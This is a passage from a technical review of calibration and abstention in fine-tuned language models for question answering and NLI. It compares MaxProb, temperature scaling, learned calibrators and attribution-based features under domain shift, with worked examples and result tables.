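| SNLI, MNLI | BERT | 90.04 | 73.52 | 2.54 | 7.03 | 3.61 |
| SNLI, MNLI | RoBERTa | 91.23 | 78.79 | 1.93 | 3.62 | 1.46 |
| QQP, TwitterPPDB | BERT | 90.27 | 87.63 | 2.71 | 8.51 | 7.15 |
| QQP, TwitterPPDB | RoBERTa | 91.11 | 86.72 | 2.33 | 9.55 | 7.86 |
| SWAG, HellaSWAG | BERT | 79.40 | 34.48 | 2.49 | 12.62 | 12.83 |
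| SWAG, HellaSWAG | RoBERTa | 82.45 | 41.68 | 1.76 | 11.93 | 11.22 |

Both models are close to calibrated in-domain, but their ECE is about two to seven times higher out of domain. The fall in accuracy does not predict this rise well. For example, BERT loses less than three points of accuracy on TwitterPPDB, yet its ECE triples.

Temperature scaling divides every score by T before the softmax. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.51 at T = 2 instead of 0.67. Changing T never changes the predicted label. A developer chooses the T that minimises the training loss on held-out labelled examples, which Guo and colleagues assume come from the same distribution as the test data. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that, at the best T, the model's average loss on the held-out examples equals the average loss that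 its own probabilities imply. The method therefore corrects an average over one dataset, and another dataset may need a different correction.

Desai and Durrett's results fit this account. They chose the temperature T on in-domain examples, and in-domain ECE fell to about 1 point or less. Out of domain, the same T roughly halved ECE on MNLI but did little on TwitterPPDB and HellaSWAG. The best T for BERT was 0.99 on SWAG and 3.61 on HellaSWAG, so no single T is right for both. If BERT gives four continuations scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the top probability is 0.72 at T = 0.99 and 0.37 at T = 3.61.

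They also tried label smoothing, which changes the training targets. With three labels, the target for the correct one becomes 0.9 instead of 1, and the other two get 0.05 each. This lowered confidence everywhere, which cut RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG from 11.93 to 2.14 but raised it on SWAG from 1.76 to 8.81. The benefit may not extend to generative models. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), language models trained with label smoothing on the question-answering dataset PopQA and tested on another, TriviaQA, had calibration errors of up to 1.0, the worst possible value.

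Even a well-chosen temperature does little for abstention, because it barely changes the ranking. Let g(j) be the gap between the top score and the score of each rival answer j. Then

1 / MaxProb = 1 + Σ exp(−g(j) / T), with the sum running over all rivals.

With two labels, the order cannot change because there is only one gap. With a few labels, it rarely changes much because the closest rival usually accounts for most of the sum. Extractive question answering leaves more room for reordering because so many spans compete. Suppose one question has a single rival span, 1 point behind, and another has 99 rivals, each 6 points behind. MaxProb is higher for the second question at T = 1 (0.80 against 0.73) but higher for the first at T = 2 (0.62 against 0.17). The effect seems small in practice. Even the image studies that Rabanser and Papernot cite in favour of temperature scaling found only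 slight gains in ranking.

A single temperature also rescales every input's logits the same way, whatever domain the input came from. With two labels, if a familiar input and an unfamiliar one both have a MaxProb of 0.6, their MaxProbs will still be equal at every temperature, even if the model's prediction on the familiar input is far more likely to be right.

### Half SQuAD, half something else

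Kamath and colleagues designed their experiment around this problem. They reasoned that users of a deployed system ask some questions that resemble its training data and some that do not, and that the developer can foresee only part of the second group. They fine-tuned the 110-million-parameter BERT on SQuAD for two epochs (passes through the data) and took out-of-domain questions from the other five datasets, which include TriviaQA and SearchQA.

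In each experiment, one of the five datasets served as known OOD data and another as unknown OOD data, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 pairings. The developer could use 2,000 known OOD questions to build an abstention method. The test set contained 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from the unknown dataset, not labeled by source. MaxProb does not use the known OOD data, so with a base model trained only on SQuAD, its average over the 20 pairings is an average over five test mixtures.

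MaxProb was lower on average for out-of-domain questions than for SQuAD questions, but the difference was too small. When MaxProb was 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time out of domain, so that value understated its accuracy on SQuAD and overstated it on out-of-domain questions.

MaxProb is underconfident on SQuAD because each training question has one reference answer, while each test question accepts several. If some annotators would mark "1911" and others "in 1911", a model may learn to split its probability between the two spans, even though the grader accepts either. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one answer per test question, MaxProb became well calibrated on SQuAD but stayed overconfident out of domain. The grading rule explains a good part of the 35-point difference, but not all of it.

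Using MaxProb to decide when to abstain, the model could answer 48.2% of questions in the mixed test sets at 80% accuracy. The best possible coverage was 74.9%. A perfect ranking would put every right answer first, then add wrong answers until accuracy fell to 80%. Since the base model averages about 60% accuracy over the mixtures, this gives a coverage of about 60/0.8, or 75%. At 90% accuracy, MaxProb's coverage was 21.1% and the best possible was 66.6%. Adding the 2,000 known OOD questions to BERT's training data raised MaxProb's coverage at 80% accuracy only to 51.8%.

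At the 80% target, 62% of the questions that the system answered came from SQuAD, and it got 92% of these right. The other 38% were out of domain, and it got 58% of those right. These averages imply that the system answered about 59% of all SQuAD questions and 37% of the others. Since the model gets 81% of SQuAD right overall, it would have got roughly 64% of the withheld SQuAD questions right, which is higher than its 58% accuracy on the out-of-domain questions that the system answered.

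Answering every SQuAD question and abstaining on the rest gives 50% coverage at 81% accuracy. This is slightly better than using the model's own probability, and it requires knowing only the source of each question.

### An example with 200 questions

Suppose a system receives 100 in-domain and 100 out-of-domain questions, and MaxProb takes only two values, high and low.

| Group | Questions | Right | Accuracy |
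|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain, high MaxProb | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| In-domain, low MaxProb | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| OOD, high MaxProb | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| OOD, low MaxProb | 70 | 28 | 40% |

The target is 80% accuracy. A MaxProb threshold that admits both high groups gives 90 answers, 78 of them right, which is 87% accuracy at 45% coverage. Lowering the threshold to the next step admits both low groups at once and drops accuracy to 69%, so the system has to stop at 45% coverage.

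If we rank the four groups by true accuracy, in the order of the table, the first three contain 130 questions, and the model gets 110 of them right. That is 85% accuracy at 65% coverage.

Within each domain, both rankings put questions with high MaxProb above those with low MaxProb. They differ only in how they order the 40 in-domain questions with low MaxProb and the 30 OOD questions with high MaxProb. MaxProb ranks the OOD questions higher, although the model is right on 70% of them and 80% of those in-domain questions. Reversing this order raises AUROC from 0.69 to 0.79 without changing the ranking within either domain.

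The coarse scale slightly exaggerates the loss of coverage. If the system could answer a random part of a group, coverage would be about 57% with MaxProb and 72.5% with the better ranking, which is still a difference of more than 15 points.

### When all the questions come from one domain

If the test set contains only the 100 in-domain questions, both rankings put the same 60 questions ahead of the same 40. If it contains only the OOD questions, both put the same 30 first. In each case the two risk-coverage curves are identical, so MaxProb does as well as the other ranking.

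Suppose that in each domain the chance of being right rises with MaxProb, but along a different curve. Replacing MaxProb with that chance does not change the order of questions within a domain, so it can help only when the system compares questions from different domains. If a share α of the test questions is in-domain, a randomly chosen pair contains one question from each domain with probability 2α(1 − α). That is 50% for an even mixture, 18% when nine questions in ten are in-domain, and zero when all the questions come from one domain.

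The same reasoning explains why Kamath and colleagues' learned calibrator lost nearly all of its advantage over MaxProb when they tested on SQuAD alone or on OOD data alone. They note that a model can be miscalibrated on unfamiliar data and still rank that data well.

MaxProb can also rank answers poorly within a single unfamiliar domain, as it did for Ye and Durrett on Adversarial SQuAD. In such cases, correcting the comparison between domains would not be enough.

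### Well calibrated, yet overconfident

The results of Desai and Durrett and those of Kamath and colleagues conflict less than citations of them suggest. Researchers cite Desai and Durrett for the claim that pretrained models are well calibrated, and Kamath and colleagues for the claim that these models are overconfident out of domain.

Desai and Durrett's claim about unfamiliar text is largely a comparison with older models. On HellaSWAG, RoBERTa's ECE of 11.93 is far below the 40.37 of a small model without pretraining, but it is still nearly seven times RoBERTa's ECE on SWAG. On TwitterPPDB, RoBERTa did worse than one of the older models, with an ECE of 9.55 against 8.38. ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but the best temperatures do. Out of domain, they were all above 1, from 1.25 to 2.79 for RoBERTa and from 1.41 to 3.61 for BERT, which means that these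 models were also overconfident.

The shifts also differed in size. BERT's accuracy fell by 17 points from SNLI to MNLI, but by 42 points from SQuAD to the average of the other five question-answering datasets.

Measuring calibration on a mixture of domains can hide the problem. At a MaxProb of 0.6, Kamath and colleagues' model is right on 80% of SQuAD questions but only 45% of OOD questions. If equal numbers of each have this MaxProb, their combined accuracy is 62.5%, and the gap that ECE measures would be only 2.5 points, even though the model is almost twice as likely to be right on the SQuAD questions.

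Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, give the exact condition under which calibration carries over to new data. They assume covariate shift. Applied to the top probability, their condition is that, for every confidence level s,

average chance of being right among familiar inputs with confidence s = the same average among unfamiliar inputs with confidence s.

The inputs may be very different. In one of their examples, familiar inputs cluster around −0.5 and unfamiliar ones around +0.5, but the model's confidence and the true label probabilities are both symmetric around zero, so the calibration error stays the same. For Kamath and colleagues' BERT model, the two averages at 0.6 are 80% and 45%, so the condition fails badly. MNLI comes closer to meeting it, at least for RoBERTa.

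The condition follows almost directly from the definition of calibration, so it mostly describes the problem rather than solving it. Checking it requires labels from the new domain or an estimate of the true probabilities. Dong and colleagues estimate these probabilities by training an additional output layer on the same network, but that layer may also be wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

### Evidence from newer models

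Fine-tuned classifiers still have this problem. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, fine-tuned two multilingual models to label social-media posts as joy, sadness, anger or fear. They used ten datasets in five languages and tested each model on the dataset it was trained on and on the others. ECE was higher on the datasets a model hadn't been trained on, rising from 12.9 to 22.6 points for one model and from 13.4 to 19.5 for the other.

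Temperature scaling helped more here than it had for Desai and Durrett on TwitterPPDB and HellaSWAG, but it had the same limitation. A temperature chosen on in-domain posts lowered the out-of-domain ECE to between 10 and 12 points. Choosing the temperature on labelled posts from the target dataset lowered it to 5.9, but developers don't have those labels for unknown OOD data.

These models were also poorly calibrated in-domain, with an ECE about five times as high as BERT's in 2020, so pretrained models are not always well calibrated on familiar text. Piccolo and colleagues also tested three systems that return a probability for each option without fine-tuning on these datasets, and the systems' ECE was only 8.8 to 9.8 points. Fine-tuning on one narrow dataset may contribute to poor calibration, but the systems differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that it does.

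Large generative models have a similar weakness. Mattei and Loureiro summarise recent work as showing that language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, but that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning make calibration worse. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a method for training models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to give better-calibrated confidences before and after they reason. The training data came from mathematics, and the tests included TriviaQA and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The method improved calibration on both, but the paper concludes that out-of-distribution calibration "remains challenging".

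These newer studies report calibration separately for each dataset, so they do not measure how much coverage a shared threshold would lose on a mixture. The closest recent evidence is a test by Terven and colleagues, who applied one fixed threshold to a confidence estimate fitted to TriviaQA. The error rate was nearly three times as high on Natural Questions as on TriviaQA.

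## Can a second model learn to spot the first one's errors?

A base model trained on SQuAD is more likely to be right on SQuAD questions than on out-of-domain (OOD) questions with the same MaxProb. A second model, the learned calibrator, can correct for this if something else about the input differs between the two kinds of question. Kamath and colleagues' calibrator used only seven numbers per question.

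### Building the calibrator

The procedure has six steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model, keeping some labelled examples out of its training data.
2. Run the base model on those held-out examples and, if available, on labelled examples of known OOD data.
3. Mark each prediction 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Describe each prediction with a few features.
5. Train a classifier to predict the mark from the features.
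6. For a new input, run the base model, compute the same features, and use the classifier's probability of a 1 as the confidence c(x).

The classifier has to be trained on held-out examples because a fine-tuned model gets most of its own training examples right. Those training examples would give the classifier few errors to learn from, and the fine-tuned model's probabilities on them would be unusually high.

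The seven features are the length of the passage, the length of the predicted answer, and the five highest softmax probabilities. All come from the input and the base model's output, so the method works even when a developer has only API access to the base model.

The classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each train on a random sample of the examples. Each tree splits its examples repeatedly, using one feature at a time. It might first separate predictions by whether the top probability is above 0.5, then by whether the passage is longer than 300 tokens. If 40 training examples end up in the same final group, or leaf, and the base model was right on 18 of them, the tree gives a score of 18/40, or 0.45, to any new prediction that lands in that leaf. The forest averages the scores of its trees. A prediction with a MaxProb of 0.6 can therefore get a lower confidence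 score when the passage is long than when it is short. Kamath and colleagues also tried logistic regression and a small neural network, and both did slightly worse.

They trained the forest on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 known OOD questions, used another 400 of each to choose its settings, and averaged the results over ten random splits of this data. For comparison, they trained a second version on the same amount of data from SQuAD alone, with 3,200 questions for training and 800 for choosing settings.

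### What it gained, and where

The table gives averages over the 20 pairings of known and unknown OOD datasets, with half of each test set from SQuAD.

| Base model trained on | Confidence score | AURC | Excess AURC | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | MaxProb | 20.54 | 10.90 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| SQuAD | Calibrator trained on SQuAD | 19.27 | 9.63 | 53.7% | 26.7% |
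| SQuAD | Calibrator trained on SQuAD and known OOD | 18.47 | 8.83 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| SQuAD and known OOD | MaxProb | 19.61 | 10.78 | 51.8% | 22.8% |

With known OOD data, the calibrator raised coverage at 80% accuracy from 48.2% to 56.1%. Adding the same data to the base model's training set instead raised coverage only to 51.8%. Retraining barely changed excess AURC, the distance from the best possible ranking, which suggests that most of its benefit came from slightly better answers rather than a better ranking. The calibrator cut excess AURC by 19% without changing any answers. The calibrator beat retraining at every amount of known OOD data that Kamath and colleagues tried.

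The calibrator trained on SQuAD alone reached 53.7%. OOD data helped, but about 70% of the improvement in coverage needed none.

The extra coverage came almost entirely from SQuAD questions. At 80% accuracy, 68% of the questions the calibrated system answered were from SQuAD, compared with 62% under MaxProb. Combined with the coverage figures, this implies that it answered about 76% of all SQuAD questions instead of 59%, and about 36% of OOD questions instead of 37%. Its accuracy on the OOD questions it answered rose only from 58.0% to 59.6%, so the calibrator mainly helped people who asked familiar questions.

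Test-time dropout, which uses no calibrator, did slightly better. It runs the base model many times, switching off a different random part of the network each time. Kamath and colleagues used the average probability of the predicted answer over 30 runs as the confidence. This gave a coverage of 57.5% at 80% accuracy and needed no OOD data. Using the variance across the runs, another common measure of uncertainty, gave only 24.5%. A calibrator that used both the averaged probabilities and the variance as features reached 60.0%, the best result in the study. The ordinary calibrator's main advantage over dropout is therefore that it needs only one run of the base model.

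### Does passage length just reveal the dataset?

Removing features from the calibrator shows which ones it relies on.

| Features removed | AURC | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.47 | 56.1% |
| Length of the predicted answer | 18.60 | 55.7% |
| Top probability | 18.61 | 55.5% |
| Second to fifth probabilities | 19.11 | 54.3% |
| Passage length | 19.79 | 51.7% |
| All five probabilities | 26.41 | 24.6% |

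The five probabilities matter most as a group, but removing only the top one has little effect because the other four carry much of the same information. Passage length is the most important single feature. Without it, the calibrator loses nearly two thirds of its AURC advantage over MaxProb, and its coverage falls to about what retraining the base model achieves.

Kamath and colleagues give two reasons why passage length could be informative. A longer passage contains more candidate answers, so there are more ways to be wrong. Length also differs greatly between datasets, so it may simply indicate whether a question comes from SQuAD.

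The second explanation is plausible given the data they used, which came from a 2019 competition on question answering across datasets. Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) report in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* that SQuAD passages average 137 tokens, while those in NewsQA, SearchQA and TriviaQA average 599, 749 and 784. A single cut-off at a few hundred tokens would separate most SQuAD questions from most questions in these three datasets. Natural Questions, at 153 tokens, would be hard to tell apart from SQuAD by length, and HotpotQA, at 232, falls in between.

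The calibrator's results on unmixed test sets also favour the second explanation. When all the test questions came from SQuAD, or all came from an OOD dataset, the calibrator had almost no advantage over MaxProb. If length mainly measured difficulty, it should have helped the calibrator rank these questions, because passages vary in length within a dataset too.

But identifying the dataset is not enough. The outlier detector that Kamath and colleagues trained on the same seven features covered only 37.9% of questions at 80% accuracy, well below MaxProb. The calibrator also beat MaxProb in all 20 pairings, including those where the unknown dataset was Natural Questions and length could reveal little. Most likely, length serves as a rough indicator of domain, and the forest uses it to adjust how it interprets the probabilities.

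This may also explain how a calibrator trained only on SQuAD can improve results on a mixture. A decision tree cannot extrapolate, so it treats a 784-token passage like the longest passages in its training data. If the base model errs more often on long SQuAD passages, the tree will also assign lower confidence to most TriviaQA questions.

A direct test would replace passage length with a label for the dataset, or use test sets whose passages all have similar lengths. If length works mainly as an indicator of domain, the calibrator will help less when a deployed system receives short passages of unfamiliar text. It could also make the system abstain too often on long passages from a familiar source.

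Kamath and colleagues also tried adding two simple features, the length of the question and the number of words it shares with the passage, but neither improved performance on the validation data. They suspect that such features have different meanings in different datasets. A long SQuAD question may be easier because it has more words to match against the passage, whereas a long HotpotQA question may join two conditions with "and", which a model trained on SQuAD handles badly.

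### Which unfamiliar data helps with which

The calibrator gained most when the known and unknown OOD datasets were similar. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web page snippets as passages, each helped with the other. NewsQA, the only other dataset that does not draw on Wikipedia, helped with both.

Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the similar sources of the passages, but length could also explain it, because these three datasets are also the ones with long passages. A calibrator trained on NewsQA could learn to discount high probabilities on long passages, and that rule would carry over to TriviaQA and SearchQA even if news articles and web snippets had nothing else in common. Source and length vary together in these pairings, so the results cannot distinguish the two explanations.

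No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA. Kamath and colleagues attribute this to its focus on questions that require several steps of reasoning, and they kept only the questions that its creators had classed as hard. According to Fisch and colleagues, crowd workers read two linked Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote questions that needed both. The questions average 22 tokens, twice as long as SQuAD's. In the competition's version, the passage contains only those two paragraphs, without the distracting ones in the original dataset.

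That format makes errors hard to predict from seven numeric features. A model that cannot combine two facts may still find the answer if only one span in the passage is of the right type, such as a date. Whether it succeeds depends on the wording of the question and passage, which the features do not describe. Passage length also helps little, because HotpotQA's passages are not much longer than SQuAD's.

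The base model shows the same pattern. Adding 2,000 TriviaQA questions to its training data raised its accuracy on SearchQA from 18.0% to 25.2%, and adding 2,000 SearchQA questions raised its accuracy on TriviaQA from 48.4% to 56.6%. None of the other four datasets improved its accuracy on HotpotQA.

### When examples from the test domain are available

The case for the calibrator depends on the test domain being unknown. When Kamath and colleagues had 2,000 labelled questions from the test domain, adding them to the base model's training data and using MaxProb gave a better AURC (16.35) than using them to train the calibrator (17.87).

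The base model's accuracy explains most of this reversal. The table's third column averages over the four models, each trained on SQuAD and 2,000 questions from one of the other OOD datasets.

| Test dataset | SQuAD only | SQuAD and 2,000 questions from another OOD dataset | SQuAD and 2,000 questions from the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.4% | 51.9% | 50.5% |
| HotpotQA | 44.9% | 43.9% | 53.6% |
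| NewsQA | 40.5% | 40.0% | 44.0% |
| Natural Questions | 42.8% | 47.3% | 54.9% |
| SearchQA | 18.0% | 24.0% | 59.8% |
| Average | 38.9% | 41.4% | 52.6% |

Questions from a different OOD dataset raise average accuracy by 2.5 points, while questions from the test dataset raise it by almost 14. SearchQA accounts for over half of the larger gain. A calibrator can withhold the 82% of SearchQA answers that are wrong, but it cannot correct them.

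Data from the test domain improved the calibrator's AURC only slightly, from 18.47 to 17.87. This counts in the calibrator's favour, because it got most of the possible benefit from a substitute dataset. It also means that a developer who can label a few thousand questions from the new domain should first use them to retrain the base model. With enough labels to keep some for the calibrator, the developer can combine the two methods.

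### Predicting confidence from the question alone

The seven features contain almost no information about the text. Kamath and colleagues examined TriviaQA questions on which the calibrator's confidence was too low. In 45% of them, the base model had to link a word such as "he" or "it" to a distant part of the text. Another 16% involved phrases unlike those in the calibrator's training data, such as "said bye bye" for "banned". A calibrator could adjust for these features of the text only if its input represented the words.

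In *Will this Question be Answered?*, Garg and Moschitti (2021) used only the words of a question to predict whether a system would answer it. They wanted to save computation at Amazon, where a question-answering system may search the web and score hundreds of candidate answers, then return nothing because its confidence is too low. To reach 90% accuracy on the answers it gives, a BERT system has to withhold 35% of its answers on SQuAD, and a RoBERTa system has to withhold 89% on ASNQ, a harder set derived from Natural Questions.

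A second RoBERTa model reads the question and predicts the confidence score that the full system would produce. If the predicted score is too low, this filter discards the question before the full system runs. Training the filter needs no human labels, because the targets are the system's own scores. On questions to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, the larger version of the filter removed 45.8% of questions. Recall, the share of all questions that the system answers correctly, fell by 4.9 points.

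They also trained a filter to predict from the question alone whether the system's answer would be right, which is closer to what a learned calibrator does. With a confidence threshold of 0.5 on ASNQ, this filter removed only 1.0% of questions and lowered recall by 0.2 points. The filter that predicted confidence removed 17.8% and lowered recall by 2.9 points. A question's wording seems to be a better guide to how confident a system will be than to whether it will be right.

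If a system is overconfident on unfamiliar questions, a filter that accurately imitates its confidence score will be too. The filter also makes its own errors on unfamiliar names. It rejected "Does Ahsoka Tano appear in the Mandalorian?", which the full system would have answered, and accepted a question about whether Jennifer Lopez had been a cheerleader for the Lakers, which the system declined to answer. Garg and Moschitti left tests across domains to future work, so their results support using the filter to save money on familiar kinds of questions.

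### Using the base model's internal representation

A calibrator can learn more about the text from the base model's hidden states, the vectors that the network computes for each token. Averaging these vectors over the question and passage gives a fixed number of features, however long the text is. XGBoost is a common classifier for so many features. It builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Translating a question into another language and back produces a paraphrase that can be used as an extra training example. On reading-comprehension benchmarks, calibrators that use information about the question and passage and train on such paraphrases have predicted correctness better than calibrators that rely mainly on the model's confidence.

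Bonnier (2025), in *Error Detection for Multimodal Classification*, applies the same idea to classifiers that combine text with images or with columns of a table. The method, called EDIP, runs the classifier on validation data and marks its errors. It then trains a random forest on the classifier's softmax output and the final hidden state of the special token that represents the whole input. With a single tree, the estimated probability of error is

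(wrong predictions in the input's leaf) / (validation examples in the input's leaf).

EDIP averages this estimate over all the trees. It therefore groups validation examples that the network represents similarly and checks how often the classifier failed on each group. In one example, a classifier had to predict a customer's star rating of a shirt from a review that praised the shirt but called its colour odd. The classifier predicted four stars when the customer had given five, and EDIP estimated a 71% probability of error.

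Bonnier compared EDIP with nine other scores on 26 combinations of classifier and dataset, drawn from seven datasets. EDIP had the highest AUROC in 15 of them and an average rank of 1.6, compared with 3.4 for MaxProb. The difference is smaller than these ranks suggest. Average AUROC over the 26 combinations was 0.779 for EDIP and 0.765 for MaxProb. The largest gain, from 0.838 to 0.886, came from one classifier that predicted whether crowdfunding projects would reach their goal. With another classifier on the same data, the AUROCs were 0.874 and 0.871.

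Bonnier also tested a forest that used only the softmax output. On the crowdfunding data, its AUROC was 0.07 to 0.10 lower than MaxProb's with all four classifiers, even though the forest had all the information that MaxProb uses. With two classes, the softmax output contains only the top probability and which class the model predicts. The forest therefore had to relearn the ranking that MaxProb takes directly from the top probability. It used its software library's default settings, under which each tree keeps splitting until its leaves contain only right or only wrong predictions. With so few features, such a tree mostly fits noise. A learned calibrator can thus be worse than no calibrator, and Varshney and colleagues found that none of the methods they compared consistently beat MaxProb.

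EDIP's results were also all measured on familiar data, because Bonnier split each dataset at random into training, validation and test sets. Hidden states may be a liability under distribution shift, because a forest that learns which regions of hidden-state space contain many errors has no training examples from regions that only unfamiliar text reaches. Passage length and five probabilities describe an input crudely, but they have some meaning on any dataset.

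### Letting a language model read everything

The most informative input for a calibrator is the full text of the question and the answer. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter language model, to judge other language models' answers. The model receives a question, the name of the model that answered, and the complete response. It is trained to output "yes" if the response is right and "no" otherwise, and the probability of "yes" serves as the confidence. The procedure is the same as that of Kamath and colleagues, except that a language model replaces the random forest and is trained on about 10,000 labelled responses from each model it judges.

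The calibrator can be a different model from the one that wrote the answer. When Xiao and colleagues trained two larger models to judge answers on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's errors better than Llama3-70B did. This is probably because Qwen2.5-72B is better at the exam, with 83.5% of its own answers correct against Llama3-70B's 78.3%. The advantage disappeared when both models made their predictions from the question alone. So a calibrator that reads both the question and the response may detect errors partly by solving the problem itself, which raises the question of whether the stronger model should answer in the first place.

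Training one calibrator on the responses of eight models worked better than training a separate one for each. AUROC rose from 0.811 to 0.865 on Gemma3-27B's answers and from 0.857 to 0.890 on Llama3.1-8B's. The shared calibrator was trained on eight times as many responses as each separate one, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. It also worked on a model whose responses were not in its training data.

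Transfer to new datasets was weaker. The shared calibrator ranked answers on a new dataset better than a calibrator trained on that dataset, but to match the other calibrator's accuracy and calibration error, it needed an adjustment fitted to labelled responses from as little as 5% of the new dataset. The order of its scores therefore carried over better than their values. A reliable order is enough when a system handles one dataset at a time and can set a threshold for each. On a mixture with a single threshold, the values also determine how familiar and unfamiliar questions rank against each other, and MaxProb got that ranking wrong.

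Terven and colleagues made no such adjustment when they moved their learned answer selector from TriviaQA to Natural Questions, where its utility was slightly below zero. They had trained it on 8,000 candidate answers to TriviaQA questions, four per question, and converted its scores into probabilities using other TriviaQA questions.

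## Do attributions reveal errors that probabilities hide?

The seven features that Kamath and colleagues used contain no information about which words a prediction depended on. For the passage about Marie Curie's Nobel Prize with the added sentence about Anna Brown, the passage length is the same whether a model answers 1911 or 1987, both answers are one token long, and the top probabilities may be equal. But the model probably relied on the name in the question if it answered 1911, and on word overlap if it answered 1987.

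Ye and Durrett tested whether a learned calibrator can use this difference. They gave it attributions, numbers that estimate how much each input token contributed to the prediction.

### Fitting a simple model around one prediction

They computed attributions with two methods, LIME and SHAP. Both need only the ability to query the base model:

1. Make many copies of the input, each with a different set of tokens replaced by a mask token.
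2. Query the base model on every copy and record the probability of its original prediction.
3. Fit a linear model that estimates this probability from which tokens are visible.

Let z(i) be 1 if token i is visible in a copy and 0 if it is masked. The linear model is

g(z) = φ(0) + Σ φ(i) × z(i), with the sum running over all n tokens,

and φ(i) is the attribution of token i. Fitting minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), with the sum running over the masked copies.

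Here f(z) is the base model's probability on a copy, π(z) sets how much that copy counts, and Ω is a penalty on large weights.

Suppose a sentiment classifier labels "not good" as negative with a probability of 0.9. This probability is 0.6 when only "not" is visible, 0.1 when only "good" is visible, and 0.5 when both are masked. A linear model fitted to these four versions with equal weights and no penalty gives "not" an attribution of 0.45 and "good" one of −0.05. It estimates 0.725 for the full phrase instead of 0.9 because it can only add the effects of single words, and "not" reverses the effect of "good".

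LIME and SHAP differ in π(z). LIME favours copies close to the original:

π(z) = exp(−d(z) / σ²),

where d(z) is the cosine distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how fast the weight falls. SHAP uses

π(z) = (n − 1) / (C(n, k) × k × (n − k)),

where k is the number of visible tokens and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of n. With these weights, the attributions approximate Shapley values, a concept from game theory. A token's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders in which the tokens could be revealed.

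The table gives both weights for an input of ten tokens, with σ² set to 0.1 and the distance computed from z.

| Visible tokens | LIME weight | SHAP weight |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.100 |

SHAP counts a copy with one visible token as heavily as a copy with nine, while LIME almost ignores it.

### From attributions to a feature vector

The attribution of the 57th token is useless to a calibrator by itself, because another passage has a different word in that place. Ye and Durrett therefore tag every token with its segment (question, passage or predicted answer) and with its segment and part of speech combined. In NLI the segments are the two sentences, and the combined tag also records whether the word occurs in both. The feature for a tag v is the sum of the attributions of all tokens that carry it:

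F(v) = Σ φ(i), over all tokens i with tag v.

Suppose the passage is "Curie won the Nobel in 1911. Brown won the Turner in 1987." The table lists made-up attributions for each word in the question "When did Curie win the Nobel?", first for a model that answers 1911 and then for one that answers 1987.

| Word | Part of speech | Attribution, answer 1911 | Attribution, answer 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
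| When | wh-word | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| did | verb | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Curie | proper noun | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| win | verb | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| the | determiner | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Nobel | proper noun | 0.15 | 0.02 |

For the right answer, the attributions sum to 0.55 over the whole question, 0.10 over wh-words, 0.05 over verbs, 0.40 over proper nouns and 0.00 over determiners. For the wrong answer, the sums in the same order are 0.48, 0.20, 0.22, 0.05 and 0.01. A calibrator could learn that a low sum for proper nouns in the question suggests a wrong answer. In both cases the question has six tokens (one wh-word, two verbs, two proper nouns and one determiner), so the tags alone cannot separate the two answers.

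With 25 parts of speech and three segments, there are 3 + 3 × 25 = 78 tags. The full vector has 163 features: 78 attribution sums, 78 features that describe the tags without attributions, and the seven features from Kamath and colleagues. For NLI, the vector has 206 features. Ye and Durrett trained a random forest on 500 labelled examples from the new domain and averaged the results over 20 random splits. As a control, they trained the same forest on the same examples without the attribution sums.

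### What attributions add to the tags

The base model was RoBERTa fine-tuned on SQuAD. The scores below are areas under the coverage-F1 curve, where higher is better. A random ranking would score about the average F1 in the second column.

| Test dataset | Average F1 | MaxProb | Seven features | Tags only | Tags and SHAP | Tags and LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial SQuAD | 68.0 | 70.9 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 82.9 | 83.9 |
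| TriviaQA | 62.1 | 76.7 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| HotpotQA | 66.3 | 75.7 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 77.8 | 78.2 |

The most informative comparison is between LIME and the tags-only control, which LIME beats by 6.4 points on Adversarial SQuAD, with a standard deviation of 1.4 across splits. When the system answers only the quarter of these questions it is most confident about, its average F1 is 92.3 with LIME and 82.9 with the control. The base model's F1 on ordinary SQuAD is 92.2, so the attack has almost no effect on that quarter.

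On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, LIME adds only 1.1 and 1.6 points, but the gains are consistent across splits, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.4.

Adversarial SQuAD suits the method unusually well. MaxProb beats a random ranking by only 2.9 points there, leaving much room for improvement, and the errors share a common cause, distractor sentences that differ from the question mainly in their names. The forest's most important feature on this dataset was the attribution to proper nouns in the question, followed by the attribution to verbs in the passage. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the most important feature was still the top probability. Attributions seem very good at exposing one manufactured type of error but only slightly useful for the mixture of errors that occurs naturally.

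### What masking does to the base model

LIME beat SHAP on all three datasets, but by at most one point. Ye and Durrett suspect that SHAP relies too much on copies of the input with few visible tokens, which may not be meaningful text.

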